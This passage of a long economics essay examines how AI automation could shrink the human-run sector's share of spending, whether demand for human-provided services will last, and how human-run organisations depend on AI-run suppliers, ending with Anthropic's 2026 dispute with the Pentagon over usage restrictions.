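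Finally, they expect the transition to be slow. Annual improvement in microprocessor performance fell from 52% in 1994–2003 to 4% in 2015–2018. They cite an estimate that employing people for computer vision tasks would stay cheaper for decades even if the cost of automation halved every year. Costs have recently fallen much faster in other areas. According to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, the price of a given level of AI performance in maths, science and games of skill has dropped about 13-fold a year since 2023. That price doesn't include installing cameras and robots in a workplace, so the estimate may still hold for much physical work, but it is a poor guide to office work.

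### Machines that buy from machines

The formula for relative spending describes consumers, but a large part of any economy is investment. When a firm builds a factory today, much of the money goes to builders, engineers and equipment makers. Even a product that looks fully automated usually depends on human work earlier in its supply chain. In his interview with Patel, Trammell said that, counting the whole chain, about half the value of American computers and electronic products goes to capital and the rest to labour. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* follows this measure by industry to see how close production has come to a loop that needs no people.

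If production became fully automated, robots would mine the materials, build the chips and assemble more robots. Patel pointed out that people may want a human barista or ballerina, but machines don't. People would divide their income between human services and machine-made goods. The money spent on machine-made goods would leave the human-run sector, and only those who own or tax the machines could bring it back. Patel added that firms might not hire people even where they were cheaper, because a person would slow down a production line designed for AI systems that think thousands of times faster.

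A large investment sector would shrink the shares in the table. Suppose investment made up 60% of all spending and went entirely to machines. With e at 0.5, the human-run sector would still get 72% of consumer spending after 20 years, but 29% of all spending. With e at 2, it would get 6%.

Robots building more robots would not necessarily reduce the human share of the economy. If one robot could build a hundred more in a year, robots would become very cheap, while the number of ballerinas would stay the same. Trammell argues that most economic models miss this because they assume that a unit of investment always costs one unit of consumption. If the price of robots fell faster than their number rose, spending on robots would shrink and human work would gain share. This would happen only if the owners of robots lost interest in having more of them.

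### Owners who keep reinvesting

Some owners might keep reinvesting most of their income indefinitely. Suppose two groups start with equal wealth and both earn 10% a year. One group spends half its income, much of it on human services, so its wealth grows 5% a year. The other spends a tenth and reinvests the rest, so its wealth grows 9%. The formula for sector shares also applies to wealth, and it gives the reinvesting group 69% of the total after 20 years, 88% after 50 and 98% after 100. What the economy produces then depends almost entirely on what that group wants. If it wants more machines, human work gets a tiny share of spending, even if everyone else values it highly.

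Rich people have always saved more than others, but their share of wealth has not grown without limit. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel explain that until now capital has needed workers. Extra hammers are worth little without hands to use them, so when the rich accumulated capital, its returns fell and wages rose. Heirs also squandered fortunes, and foundations gave them away. If machines can replace workers, extra capital stays useful and no longer raises wages. AI advisers and long-lasting trusts could also protect fortunes from careless heirs.

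About a quarter of Americans already have no wealth or are in debt, and 42% owned no shares in 2022. Poorer households hold much of their wealth in housing, which Trammell and Patel expect to gain little from automation.

Imas replied in the interview that returns to capital would fall as people had enough of what it produced, and that rich owners would then spend more. He added that people usually accumulate wealth to win admiration, and eventually buy things with it or build libraries. Patel answered that owners built the libraries when they were about to die, and that a few people who care only about accumulating would be enough to concentrate wealth, because their share grows fastest. Imas admitted he had no answer if wealth became that concentrated.

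The savers' argument needs very long periods and stable property rights, and it assumes that governments don't tax the reinvesting group heavily. Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, criticized it for mixing separate questions, such as how easily machines replace workers, how fast equipment wears out and who really pays a tax on capital. The argument is therefore weak as a forecast for the next 20 years, but stronger as a reason not to rely on consumers' tastes over a century.

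### How large the gap might be

The 10% growth rate in the worked example is far above what most economists expect. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed economists, AI industry and policy experts, highly accurate forecasters and members of the public about the American economy, and the median respondent in every group expected growth of 2.5% a year. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the survey, economists gave a 14% chance to a scenario of rapid progress, in which AI in 2030 can run businesses as well as a competent chief executive. Even in that scenario, their median forecast for growth in 2050 was 3.5%, with an 80% range from 1% to 7%. AI experts expected 5.3%, as Morningstar's *AI Isn't the Boom, or the Bust, Many Expect* reports.

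Some economists expect much faster growth. Karger and colleagues cite a model by Anton Korinek of an economy with artificial general intelligence, in which productivity could grow more than 18% a year. They also cite Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who give explosive growth by 2100 about a 50% chance if AI can broadly replace human labour. By contrast, Daron Acemoglu estimates that AI adds only about 0.07 percentage points a year to growth in total factor productivity, the part of economic growth that extra workers and machines don't explain.

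These forecasts describe the whole economy, so the human-run sector's share is its starting share multiplied by exp(−(g − h) × t), where g is the economy's total growth rate, h is the sector's growth rate and t is the number of years. For a sector that starts at 30% of the economy and grows 1% a year, the shares at constant prices are as follows.

| Growth of the whole economy | Share after 20 years | Share after 40 years |
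|---|---|---|
| 2.5% (survey median) | 22% | 16% |
| 3.5% (economists, rapid progress) | 18% | 11% |
| 5.3% (AI experts, rapid progress) | 13% | 5% |
| 7% (top of economists' range) | 9% | 3% |
| 18% (Korinek's model) | 1% | 0.03% |

On the median forecast, the sector would remain a large part of the economy for a generation, and supporters would have decades to adjust its protections. In Korinek's model, it would become marginal within 20 years. Knowing more about AI progress wouldn't by itself settle which case applies. Karger and colleagues found that experts disagree mainly about how highly capable AI would affect the economy, and less about how soon it will arrive.

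The economists who expected modest growth mostly pointed to slow adoption, shortages of energy and chips, and tasks that still need people. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) take a related view in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly and consider the technology transformative, but they think its effects will spread only as fast as people and organisations change. Two of them had already argued in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI is a transformative technology like electricity or the internet, rather than a separate species.

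If they are right, the size of the growth gap depends partly on the shields. Licensing rules, professional norms and cautious managers slow the AI-run part, so a country that protects many sectors would see a smaller gap. Kapoor and colleagues do not recommend this. They accept that slowing change can provide time, but think preserving existing arrangements for their own sake blocks real benefits, and cite resistance to self-driving cars as an example. Patel and Trammell doubt that such restraints will last. Trammell regards the rules that require human judges, jurors and licensed professionals as transitional, because he expects more efficient AI-run political systems to outcompete the others.

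Current statistics don't settle the dispute. Haver Analytics reports that labour's share of income in the United States fell from 69% to 61% between 2000 and 2022, but it finds no further fall caused by AI up to early 2026. Imas suspects that changes in accounting explain some of the earlier decline. Growth is also hard to measure. Epoch AI estimates that American statistics miss most of Nvidia's domestic income and so understate growth by about 0.3 percentage points, an error that could reach 2 points by 2028. The gap between a protected sector and the AI-run economy could therefore widen for some time before official figures showed it.

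### What a small share costs

People lose bidding power when their share of the economy falls. Suppose the land in the earlier example, which an AI-run company wants and a theatre occupies, goes to auction. If the theatre's income has risen by a fifth in 20 years and the company's has risen sevenfold, the theatre will lose. The same is true of electricity, chips and anything else in limited supply. For bidding, a sector's share of spending matters more than its share of physical output, because spending on the sector is its income. If e is 0.5, human-run organisations would have plenty of money to bid with.

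Political money works similarly. Trammell lists goods that people value mainly for having more of them than their rivals, including advertising, legal services, military equipment and political persuasion. If every organisation spent 1% of its income on lobbying, the human-run sector's lobbying budget in the worked example at constant prices would rise by 22% in 20 years, but its share of all lobbying money would fall from 30% to 6.6%. Concentrated ownership would make this worse. In the rapid scenario, the surveyed economists expected the richest 10% of American households to hold 80% of the country's wealth by 2050, a level last reached in 1939.

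Living standards need not fall with the share. If machine-made goods get much cheaper, someone whose income rises slowly can still buy more every year. Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, argue that a falling labour share is more likely to raise wages than to lower them. In their model, wages are highest at a particular labour share, which depends only on capital per worker. If the labour share is above that level, further automation lowers it and raises wages. The main exception is scarce land and energy, where AI-run firms could outbid people and make housing and heating more expensive.

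Legal rights don't automatically shrink with a sector's share of the economy. A nurse has one vote whether her sector is 30% of the economy or 1%. Trammell and Patel think that democracy could survive the loss of labour's economic weight, but only with deliberate effort. They compare it to physical fitness, which people used to get from their work and now have to get from a gym. Others, including Thompson and colleagues, fear that the owners of AI firms would turn their wealth into political power.

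How well a right survives probably depends on how much money affects its enforcement. Trammell observes that extra legal spending may become almost useless once both sides have competent lawyers, because the evidence then decides the case. If so, a theatre with a clear lease could still win in court against a company 85 times its size. But it would have much less chance of stopping that company from persuading the legislature to change lease law.

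## Whether people will keep paying for human-provided goods and decisions

In the worked example, the human-run sector's share of spending after 20 years could be 15% or 72%, depending on how readily buyers accept machine-made substitutes. That depends on why they wanted a person. A patient who only wants a correct diagnosis will move to an AI-run clinic once it is better and cheaper, but a patient who wants a doctor beside her when she hears the diagnosis may keep paying for one.

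Alex Imas, an economist at the University of Chicago and Google DeepMind, expects the second kind of demand to grow. In *What will be scarce?*, he uses the name "relational sector" for goods and services whose value depends partly on being provided by a human. He includes teaching, nursing, therapy, childcare and hospitality as well as art and handmade clothes. His opening example is Starbucks, which automated more of its coffee-making to raise its margins, decided this was a mistake, and began hiring more baristas per store. One chain's change of mind is weak evidence, and its chief executive credited ceramic cups and better seats, which don't require baristas, as well as handwritten notes, which do.

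### What richer people buy

Imas argues that when machines make things cheap, customers are in effect richer, and they spend more of the savings on some things than on others. In 1900 about 40% of American workers farmed, and now fewer than 2% do, although Americans eat more than they did. Spending shifted first to manufactured goods and then to services. If people who already have plenty of machine-made goods mostly want teachers, carers and restaurants, spending and jobs will move there next. The Baumol effect would reinforce this, but Imas thinks the relational sector could grow even if machines cut costs equally everywhere.

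For evidence he relies mainly on Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri (2020), *Structural Change with Long-run Income and Price Effects*. They asked how much of workers' move from farms to factories to services came from people reacting to changing prices, and how much from people wanting different things as they grew richer. They estimated a model from household spending in the United States and the post-war records of 39 countries, and found that rising income explained over 73% of the shift in employment that the model predicts. The pull towards services also didn't fade at higher incomes, though many earlier models had assumed it would. Comin and colleagues note that an earlier study of American data, using a different model, gave prices and incomes roughly equal roles.

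Their model adds one term to the elasticity formula:

relative quantity = constant × (relative price)^−e × (real income)^d

Here e is the elasticity of substitution, as before, and d measures how much faster demand for the human-run sector's goods grows than demand for other goods as people get richer. The worked example set d to zero, and with e at 2 the human-run sector's share of spending fell from 30% to 15% in 20 years. If real income rises fivefold in that time, as the example roughly implies, the sector would keep 21% of spending with d at 0.5 and 28% with d at 1. A moderate income effect could offset most of the decline.

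But Comin and colleagues estimated the effect for agriculture, manufacturing and services, and "services" covers everything from nursing to telephone contracts. Until recently, only people could do most of this work, so the data show that richer people want more nursing but can't show whether they would want a human nurse if a robot were as good.

Imas adds evidence from what rich households buy now. In 2022 the top fifth of American households spent about 4.3 times as much as the bottom fifth, and the ratio was much larger for dining out, entertainment and education. He cites the economist Joachim Hubmer, who found that richer households spend a larger share of their budgets on things that take a lot of labour to produce. Hubmer also found that labour's share of income in the United States fell anyway, because firms kept finding new uses for machines.

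### Wanting what others cannot have

Imas also gives a psychological reason to expect this demand to last. People can have enough food or furniture, but he thinks they never have enough of what other people want and can't get, because that desire depends on comparison.

*Superiority-Seeking and the Preference for Exclusion* (Imas and Madarász, 2023) tested whether people will pay more for a good when others are barred from buying it. In a laboratory, 118 people each wrote down the most they would pay for a custom T-shirt. The experimenter then drew a random price, and anyone who had offered at least that much bought the shirt at the drawn price, so nobody gained by understating what it was worth to them. In some sessions, the experimenter first rolled a die and publicly barred a few people from buying. Those who could still buy offered nearly 50% more than people in the other sessions, and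 the median offer doubled from $2.50 to $5.

A later study repeated the test online and anonymously, with 100 people and an art print. The median offer rose by 50% when participants knew that only 60 of them would get the chance to buy. Imas's summary, that willingness to pay roughly doubled, fits the first study better than this one. A third study, with 446 people, supports his explanation. Offers rose with the number of people who might be shut out, but not when participants knew that those people wanted the print less than they did.

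These results don't depend on a human making the product. A T-shirt is an ordinary manufactured good, and Imas and Madarász mention the streetwear brand Supreme, which sells fairly standard clothes in small quantities at high prices. An AI-run firm could do the same by numbering its products and making only a hundred.

Imas's newer work with Graelin Mandel addresses this problem. They asked people to bid real money for physical art prints and varied what they told bidders about AI's role in making them. Bidders valued a human-made print 44% more when it was the only copy than when it was one of many. For an AI-made print, the increase was 21%. Imas thinks buyers regard anything AI makes as endlessly reproducible, whatever the seller promises about the number of copies. He put the result more strongly in his interview with Patel, saying it made no difference whether there was one copy of an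 AI print or 500. By either account, exclusivity adds more value to human-made prints, but in the published figures AI-made prints still gain about half as much.

*Human-Provenance Verification should be Treated as Labor Infrastructure in AI-Saturated Markets* reports that Mandel and Imas also found that even slight AI involvement disproportionately reduced a work's value in these auctions. This complicates Imas's wider case, because he expects most relational jobs to be mixed, with AI doing the paperwork and a doctor talking to the patient. If patients reacted as the bidders did, using AI for the paperwork alone would remove much of the premium they would pay for a human doctor. They probably wouldn't, since few patients care who fills in the insurance form, but in that case the art auctions are a poor guide to what they would pay for a doctor.

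### New things to buy

Trammell accepts that people value human work but expects its share of spending to dwindle. In his essay *Is labor a luxury in the long run?*, he imagines economists in Mongolia in the year 1000. They could have reasoned that people would eventually have enough horses, cheese and yurts, that a song would always take a singer, and that spending would therefore shift to songs. After a thousand years of growth, spending on singers is a tiny share of the economy, and people buy cars and smartphones, which no number of horses could have replaced. In the United States today, wages in arts, entertainment and recreation total less than 0.6% of GDP.

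Trammell finds the same pattern within single markets. If Americans could choose only between Coke and 7Up, and the supply of 7Up grew without limit, Coke would take a growing share of soda spending. Instead, other companies invented hundreds of drinks, and the original Coca-Cola fell from over half of American soda sales in 1940 to under a fifth. High prices for something scarce encourage inventors to look for substitutes. Inventors have so far had trouble replacing haircuts, nursing and teaching, but he attributes this to human abilities that nothing else has had. After full automation, only the fact that humans provide these services would protect them from substitutes. He concedes that this may be enough in some cases, since people pay more to watch humans play chess than to watch computers, which play better.

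People also have a limited number of hours. A simplified version of Trammell's model shows why this matters:

satisfaction = (1 − L) × q + L

L is the fraction of time a person spends on human-provided experiences, and q is the satisfaction she would get from spending all her time on machine-made ones. Once q exceeds 1, she does best to spend no time on human-provided experiences, even if they are free. Trammell compares this to people who prefer a driverless taxi and wouldn't take one with a driver at any price. The result is extreme because the formula assumes that nobody tires of either kind of experience. Someone who likes variety would still go to an occasional concert. Time also doesn't limit all human work equally. A song that took years to write can last three minutes, so a listener can enjoy a great deal of labour in little time.

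Imas told Patel that most relational work is one part of an ordinary job, so singers are the wrong comparison. A doctor fills in forms, calls drug companies and talks to patients. AI can take over the first two tasks, and if patients will pay extra for a person to do the third, the job belongs to the relational sector. Education, care, hospitality, therapy and local services together employ nearly 50 million Americans, far more than the arts.

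He also narrowed his claim, saying only that workers will move into relational work and that this work will remain a substantial part of the economy. He thinks labour's share of income may well shrink.

Imas and Trammell therefore disagree less than their essays suggest. Trammell accepted that if medicine and coffee are partly relational, spending on human contact may have grown a lot over the centuries and could grow further. They still disagree about whether the habits of today's rich show what other people will buy as they get richer. Imas thinks they do, because rich people can already buy excellent machine-made goods and choose human service anyway. Trammell replies that someone studying rich households in medieval England would have seen the same taste for personal service, but would have been wrong about what ordinary people would buy once they were richer than those households. The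 machine-made goods that would tempt today's billionaires away from their personal chefs may not exist yet.

Trammell's argument is stronger for the very long run, since Imas's formal model contains no new kinds of goods. Over the next few decades, Imas has the stronger case, because most of those 50 million jobs exist now and involve dealing with people. But 50 million is closer to an upper bound than an estimate, because it counts everyone in those industries, including people whose customers would hardly notice their absence.

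The word "substantial" is also too vague to settle much about influence. Labour's share of income could fall from 60% to 10%, and Imas could still call the relational sector substantial. Trammell points out that if labour's share levelled off below 5%, or if a few star entertainers earned nearly all labour income, wealth would become about as concentrated as if labour's share fell to zero.

Imas has proposed collecting some of the missing data by offering people several versions of the same service, one produced entirely by machines and others in which a person does a single task, and measuring how much more they would pay for each. Repeating this at different prices would give separate estimates of e for doctors, tutors and waiters. Patel objected that nobody can survey demand for goods that don't exist yet. Researchers could partly address this by following the same households for years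 to see whether they spend less on human services each time an attractive new machine-made product arrives. Utah's prescription pilots could supply data sooner, since patients there can already choose between a free AI and a doctor who charges.

### Presence, origin and accountability

People who say they want a human may want quite different things. The proposal for human-provenance verification distinguishes three of them, and each faces a different kind of competition.

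Some buyers want a person's presence. A therapy patient may care that someone has chosen to listen to her and could have been elsewhere. AI already competes with people here, because people form emotional bonds with companion chatbots such as Replika. The proposal suggests that these chatbots mostly serve people who had no human alternative, and that patients and pupils will be less willing to switch to AI. Trammell's argument about time also applies most strongly to presence, because an hour spent with a therapist can't be spent on anything else.

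Other buyers care that a person made the product, even if they never meet the maker. A handmade bowl, for example, takes up none of its owner's time and little space. Its human origin is also easy to fake.

Accountability is the third reason. A patient may want a doctor who would lose her licence after a reckless decision, and a company may want an engineer who will answer in court for a bridge. This demand doesn't depend on the human being better at the work. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) expect accountability to become more valuable as AI gets cheaper, because people will be short of ways to check what AI systems have done and will pay those who can vouch for the results and bear the losses if they are wrong. But an insurance company can bear losses too, so an AI-run clinic with a good policy would satisfy a patient who mainly wants compensation when something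 goes wrong. Only those who want a particular person to answer for the decision need a human.

### What people pay when the choice is real

When researchers ask for opinions, people usually rate AI work lower. Open Forum's *Of art and artifice* describes a study in which respondents devalued writing labelled as AI-generated across 16 experiments. Columbia Business School reports an exercise in which participants valued art with an AI label 62% less than art with a human label. However, they rated the human work as more creative and valuable only when they saw it next to AI work. A gallery that shows only human work might therefore miss the benefit of that contrast.

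Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, tested whether such opinions affect what people do. They gave 654 Americans the first part of a short story that GPT-4 had written in the style of the author Jason Brown. Half believed Brown had written it, and the researchers told the other half it was by ChatGPT. Halfway through, participants said how much of a fifty-cent bonus they would give up to read the ending, and how many minutes of typing they would do for it.

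Readers who knew about ChatGPT rated the story clearly lower, especially for authenticity. But they offered almost as much money (a difference of 0.2 cents) and almost as much work. About 37% of participants said they would pay more for human writing, but those people didn't offer more for it either. The stakes were tiny and the readers had already started the story, so the study is weak evidence of which book they would pick up in a shop. It does suggest that surveys overstate how much more people will pay for human writing.

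*Creative destruction* (2026) reports an experiment with a small market for games that differed in quality. When buyers didn't know who had designed the games, they would pay 6.8 cents more for AI-designed games than for human-designed ones. When the researchers made it very clear that no human had been involved in the AI games, the gap was 6.0 cents, which is statistically indistinguishable from 6.8. The paper concludes that consumers showed no intrinsic preference for human products, although they knew how much effort human designers had put in.

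The art auctions had the opposite result, and those bidders also paid real money. One plausible explanation is that people buy a print to own and display, but use a story or a simple game once. If so, a premium for human origin would last for unique objects but be small in the much larger entertainment market.

None of these studies tests the price gaps that matter most. In the worked example, the relative price of human-run services rises 2.5-fold to 37-fold over 20 years, depending on the elasticity. A person who gives up a few cents for a human author might not pay several times as much for a human tutor as for an AI one.

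Care and advice may differ from entertainment because the stakes are higher. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) surveyed 289 American adults who had used AI. Each judged nine of 45 tasks from different parts of life. They were more willing to hand over travel and communication tasks than those involving physical health, mental health or professional work. Describing what they wanted in their own words, many said they would let AI do much of a task but wanted a person to supervise it or have the final say.

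The survey also gives reasons to doubt that these preferences are fixed. People who expected to save money wanted more automation, and so did people who had already used AI for the task. Reluctance may fade with experience, or enthusiasts may simply have tried AI first, and a survey taken once can't distinguish these explanations. The earlier work that Wheeler and colleagues review is mixed. People trust an algorithm less after they see it make a mistake, even if it still outperforms humans, so experience with unreliable AI could strengthen the preference for a person.

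The same review mentions that patients resist medical AI partly because they fear it will overlook what is unusual about them. That fear is about how well the AI works, so patients could lose it if an AI doctor remembered every detail of their history. Better AI would not remove a wish for a doctor who can be held responsible. Surveys that only ask whether people prefer a human doctor don't separate these two reasons, so they probably overstate how much demand for human doctors would remain as AI improves.

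The survey's nine areas of life did not include courts or government offices, and its results don't easily apply to them. A patient who prefers a human doctor can often pay for one, but a defendant can't choose a judge, and someone applying for a building permit has to accept whatever official or system the council uses. People's preferences affect these decisions mainly through voting. They might vote to keep human judges for much longer than they would pay for human tutors, because the cost of judges is spread over all taxpayers, though they might also vote for faster courts.

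### Knowing that a person did the work

Half of the participants in Abel and Johnson's study read an AI-written story believing that an acclaimed author had written it. Buyers in many markets also cannot tell from the product who made it, even after using it. Economists call such qualities "credence" attributes.

False labels can destroy a market in human work even if many people would pay for it. Suppose a customer would pay $30 for a handmade bowl and $10 for an identical machine-made one, and that a potter needs $25 to make a living. If the customer can trust the label, the potter sells her bowls. If half of the bowls labeled "handmade" are fakes, a sensible customer will pay about $20 for any of them, which is too little for the potter to stay in business. Her departure makes the remaining labels even less reliable. Providers who secretly use AI would do the same damage to tutoring or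 legal advice.

Each reason for wanting a human needs a different check. Presence is easy to confirm when a therapist is in the room but hard to confirm on a screen. Confirming an object's origin requires some evidence of how it was made. For accountability, a public register can show who is legally responsible for a decision, but not whether that person thought about it.

At first, buyers can commission work from makers they know personally. This stops working as the market grows and imitations improve, which creates demand for certifiers. Technical standards such as Content Credentials already record a file's history, including whether AI tools changed it, but that history doesn't show whether a person's judgement mattered to the result. Under the provenance proposal, certificates would state who wrote something, who reviewed it, who is legally responsible and who dealt with the customer.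 That would suit mixed work better than a single "human-made" stamp, since a lawyer may use AI for research and still decide what to advise.

Certification can harm the workers it is meant to help. The surest way to prove that someone did a job unaided is to record them doing it, and the proposal warns that employers could use such recordings for surveillance. A platform that controls the certificates could also keep most of the premium, because workers who left would lose their verified work history. The proposal therefore recommends certificates that workers can take with them and that confirm a person's role without constant monitoring. Poorer workers, including many carers, may find even a well-designed certificate too expensive.

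Reliable labels would not create demand for human-made goods where none existed. *Creative destruction* told buyers who had made each game, and they still paid more for the AI-made ones.

### Paying for a barista and paying for a judge

If Imas is right, tens of millions of people will have work because customers want a human. This would support the premise that someone keeps paying for a human-run sector, but the work would seldom involve decisions that matter outside it. A barista, for example, decides how to treat her customers. Paying for human judges and auditors may also keep people making decisions that matter more widely, since a judge can order a ministry to release a prisoner and an auditor can refuse to approve a company's accounts.

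Customers are a much more dependable source of money for a barista than for an auditor. The barista's customers choose the café and enjoy the result themselves. An auditor protects investors and the public, but the company under audit usually hires her, and it may prefer someone cheap and lenient. According to the provenance proposal, law does more than economics to maintain the minimum demand for accountable professionals, because regulations require a licensed human to take responsibility even when AI does the work. If a legislature dropped that requirement, few of the people auditors protect could hire one themselves.

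Even with the requirement in force, the buyer may get only a human signature. The proposal lists "liability laundering" as the main danger in this kind of work. A hospital could pay a doctor to accept the blame for treatments that an AI system had chosen, and patients would see a human name on every form. Catalini and colleagues describe how a firm might drift into this after starting with an arrangement in which people set the goals, AI does the work, and other people check and guarantee the results. Junior staff no longer do the routine work that used to teach them the job, so fewer people learn to check the AI's work. Senior staff turn their knowledge into training data for their replacements. AI output grows faster than anyone can review it, and firms profit from releasing it unreviewed. The remaining professionals would then increasingly be paid for bearing risk rather than making decisions.

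Some of the demand for human decisions doesn't require a professional. Many of the people Wheeler and colleagues surveyed wanted a human to have the final say over tasks such as managing money or answering messages, and the obvious person for that role is the user. She can let an AI system prepare a payment and approve it with one tap. If she understands what she is approving and sometimes refuses, a person still makes the decision, but nobody is paid to make it.

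## Dependence on suppliers, energy and infrastructure run by AI

An organisation with human staff, loyal customers and a secure budget still depends on suppliers. A city hospital, for example, needs drugs, electricity, laboratory tests and software. If AI-run firms supply them, those firms can influence the hospital without replacing any of its staff. They can stop deliveries, raise prices, or sell software that steers doctors' decisions. Their power depends partly on how much the hospital buys from them, and even more on whether it could manage without them.

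### Total AI content

An organisation's own accounts understate its dependence, because its suppliers have suppliers too. Suppose a hospital buys 30% of its inputs from AI-run firms and another 20% from human-run firms that are themselves half dependent on AI-run firms. Its total AI content is

30% + (20% × 50%) = 40%

This assumes that the other half of its inputs contains nothing from AI-run firms at any stage. In general,

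total AI content = a + b₁c₁ + b₂c₂ + …

where a is the share of inputs that comes directly from AI-run firms, each b is the share that comes from another supplier, and each c is that supplier's own total AI content. Suppliers also buy from each other, so the equations for all organisations have to be solved together. The economist Wassily Leontief developed this method in the 1930s to trace how much coal or steel went into other products.

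Trading with each other doesn't free human-run organisations from dependence on AI-run firms. Suppose each spends 20% of its budget on AI-run firms, 40% on other human-run organisations like itself, and 40% on wages. The share of its budget that reaches AI-run firms, directly or through suppliers, is then c = 0.2 + 0.4c, which gives 33%. If these organisations move half of their trade with each other to cheaper AI-run firms, the share rises to 50%, even though none of them has dismissed anyone.

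Total AI content measures the share of the sector's money that ends up with AI-run firms, but it is a poor guide to control because it falls when AI-made goods get cheaper. If the hospital in the first example paid 90% less for the same AI-made inputs, its total AI content would drop from 40% to about 6%, but it would need those inputs as much as before.

### The critical-input test

A critical input is something whose loss stops an organisation, however little it costs. Electricity may be 2% of a hospital's costs, but without it the operating theatres, ventilators and records all stop. To find critical inputs, a manager can ask how long the hospital could run without each purchase and how long a replacement would take to arrive. An input is dangerous if replacing it would take longer than the hospital could run without it. A generator with three days of fuel covers a one-day power cut, but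 a hospital that can work on paper for three weeks is in trouble if a new records system takes a year.

Economists often judge an industry's importance by its sales. Charles Hulten showed in 1978 that this works for small disruptions. For example, if productivity falls by 1% in an industry with sales worth 4% of GDP, total output falls by about 0.04%. David Baqaee and Emmanuel Farhi showed in 2019 that the rule can fail badly for large disruptions when buyers have no good substitute.

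The critical-input test can also overstate dependence. When Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, it supplied more than half of Germany's gas imports, and some German industrialists predicted economic collapse if the gas stopped. Rüdiger Bachmann and other economists estimated that an immediate cut-off would cost between 0.5% and 3% of GDP. Russia had shut the main pipeline by September, and the economy did not collapse, partly because firms found substitutes that they had said did not exist. But Germany had several months to prepare, a mild winter and enough money to buy gas elsewhere, so a small hospital trust could not count on adapting as well.

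### How suppliers gain power

A supplier can exploit a customer's dependence without cutting off supply. Suppose a hospital chooses among many firms' records systems and picks one that costs $1 million a year, then spends $6 million fitting its equipment and training to that system. Rivals charge the same, but switching would cost another $6 million, so the hospital now effectively has only one possible supplier. When it renews for five years, the firm can raise its price by almost $1.2 million a year without making it cheaper to switch. Economists call this hold-up.

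Rijkswaterstaat, the Dutch agency for roads and waterways, faced this problem after Broadcom bought the software company VMware in 2023 and replaced permanent licences with subscriptions. The new terms would have cost the agency about 85% more. In June 2025 a Dutch court ordered Broadcom to keep supporting the agency for up to two years while it moved to other software. Hold-up may be rarer than the theory suggests, because suppliers care about their reputations. Ronald Coase examined the textbook example, in which the car-body maker Fisher Body supposedly exploited General Motors in the 1920s, and concluded that it had not happened.

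In *The External Control of Organizations* (1978), Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik set out a wider theory, resource dependence, arguing that organisations respond to whoever controls the resources they need, even when they are formally independent. Dependence grows with the importance of the resource, the supplier's freedom to decide who gets it, and the lack of alternatives. Importance depends partly on how critical the resource is, and they also used electricity as an example of a critical resource. Dependence gives the supplier power only when the customer needs the supplier more than the supplier needs the customer, since a supplier that would go bankrupt without a customer can't easily dictate to it.

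The growth gap makes dependence more lopsided. In the worked example at constant prices, once the human-run sector has shrunk to 6.6% of the economy, a typical AI-run supplier would make about 7% of its sales to human-run organisations. Those organisations might still buy 40% of their inputs from AI-run suppliers. Losing one hospital as a customer would hardly affect the supplier. The hospital could still be treated well. A household has no bargaining power over an electricity company, but it gets electricity because the company profits from supplying it and the law usually requires it to.

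### When critical inputs failed

The best-documented outages show how long well-staffed organisations can manage without something they need, but not how AI-run firms would behave, because people did most of the work at the suppliers involved.

In May 2021, criminals encrypted much of the computer network of Ireland's public health service, which then shut down all its systems. Doctors and nurses kept working, often with pen and paper, but the service cancelled many appointments. The attackers handed over a decryption key after six days, but the service needed until 21 September, more than four months after the attack, to decrypt all its servers and restore nearly all its applications.

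A June 2024 cyberattack on Synnovis, a company that runs laboratories for several London hospitals, shows the danger of depending on a supplier. The hospitals still had their surgeons, but they could not match patients' blood at the usual rate. The health service appealed for donors with type O blood, which is safer to give when the match is uncertain. Two hospital trusts postponed more than 10,000 outpatient appointments and 1,700 planned procedures.

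The critical input in the American case was a payment system. Change Healthcare, which processed about 15 billion medical transactions a year, went offline after a cyberattack in February 2024. In an American Hospital Association survey of nearly 1,000 hospitals, 94% reported financial harm and 74% reported direct effects on patient care. Staff could treat patients but could not easily bill insurers, so how long a hospital could wait for the system to return depended largely on its cash.

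A fault can spread as widely without an attacker. On 19 July 2024 a defective update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Researchers who had been scanning 2,232 American hospitals detected disruption at about a third of them. Most affected services returned within six hours, because engineers quickly found the fault and staff could repair machines by hand.

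Organisations may not be able to repeat such efforts once their staff have lost the necessary skills. An AI-run supplier may also have nobody who can do the repairs, but its AI systems might find a fault faster than people could.

### Few suppliers, many customers

Governments buy computing from a small number of companies. In mid-2025 Amazon, Microsoft and Google had about 63% of the world market for cloud infrastructure, according to Synergy Research Group, and about 70% in Europe. Britain's competition authority found that Amazon and Microsoft each had 30–40% of British cloud spending. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle share the Pentagon's main cloud contract, worth up to $9 billion. These are shares of the whole market or of one contract, and no comparable figure covers everything governments buy. Such figures can also understate concentration, since most of an agency's ten software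 suppliers may run on the same cloud.

A supplier may withdraw because its own government requires it to. In 2025 the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court lost access to his Microsoft email after the United States imposed sanctions on him. Microsoft said it had never stopped serving the court itself. The court later decided to replace Microsoft's office software with a German open-source product.

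### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 two American courts had to decide whether Anthropic's influence, as a supplier, over its AI was a threat to the US government, which had bought it. The Pentagon and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. Anthropic's terms for military customers allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

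In January Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered that AI contracts allow "any lawful use". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 24 February Hegseth gave it three days to drop them too. He threatened either to label the company a "supply chain risk", which would exclude it from military work, or to compel it to supply Claude under a law for goods essential to national defence. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and the formal "supply chain risk" designation followed within days.

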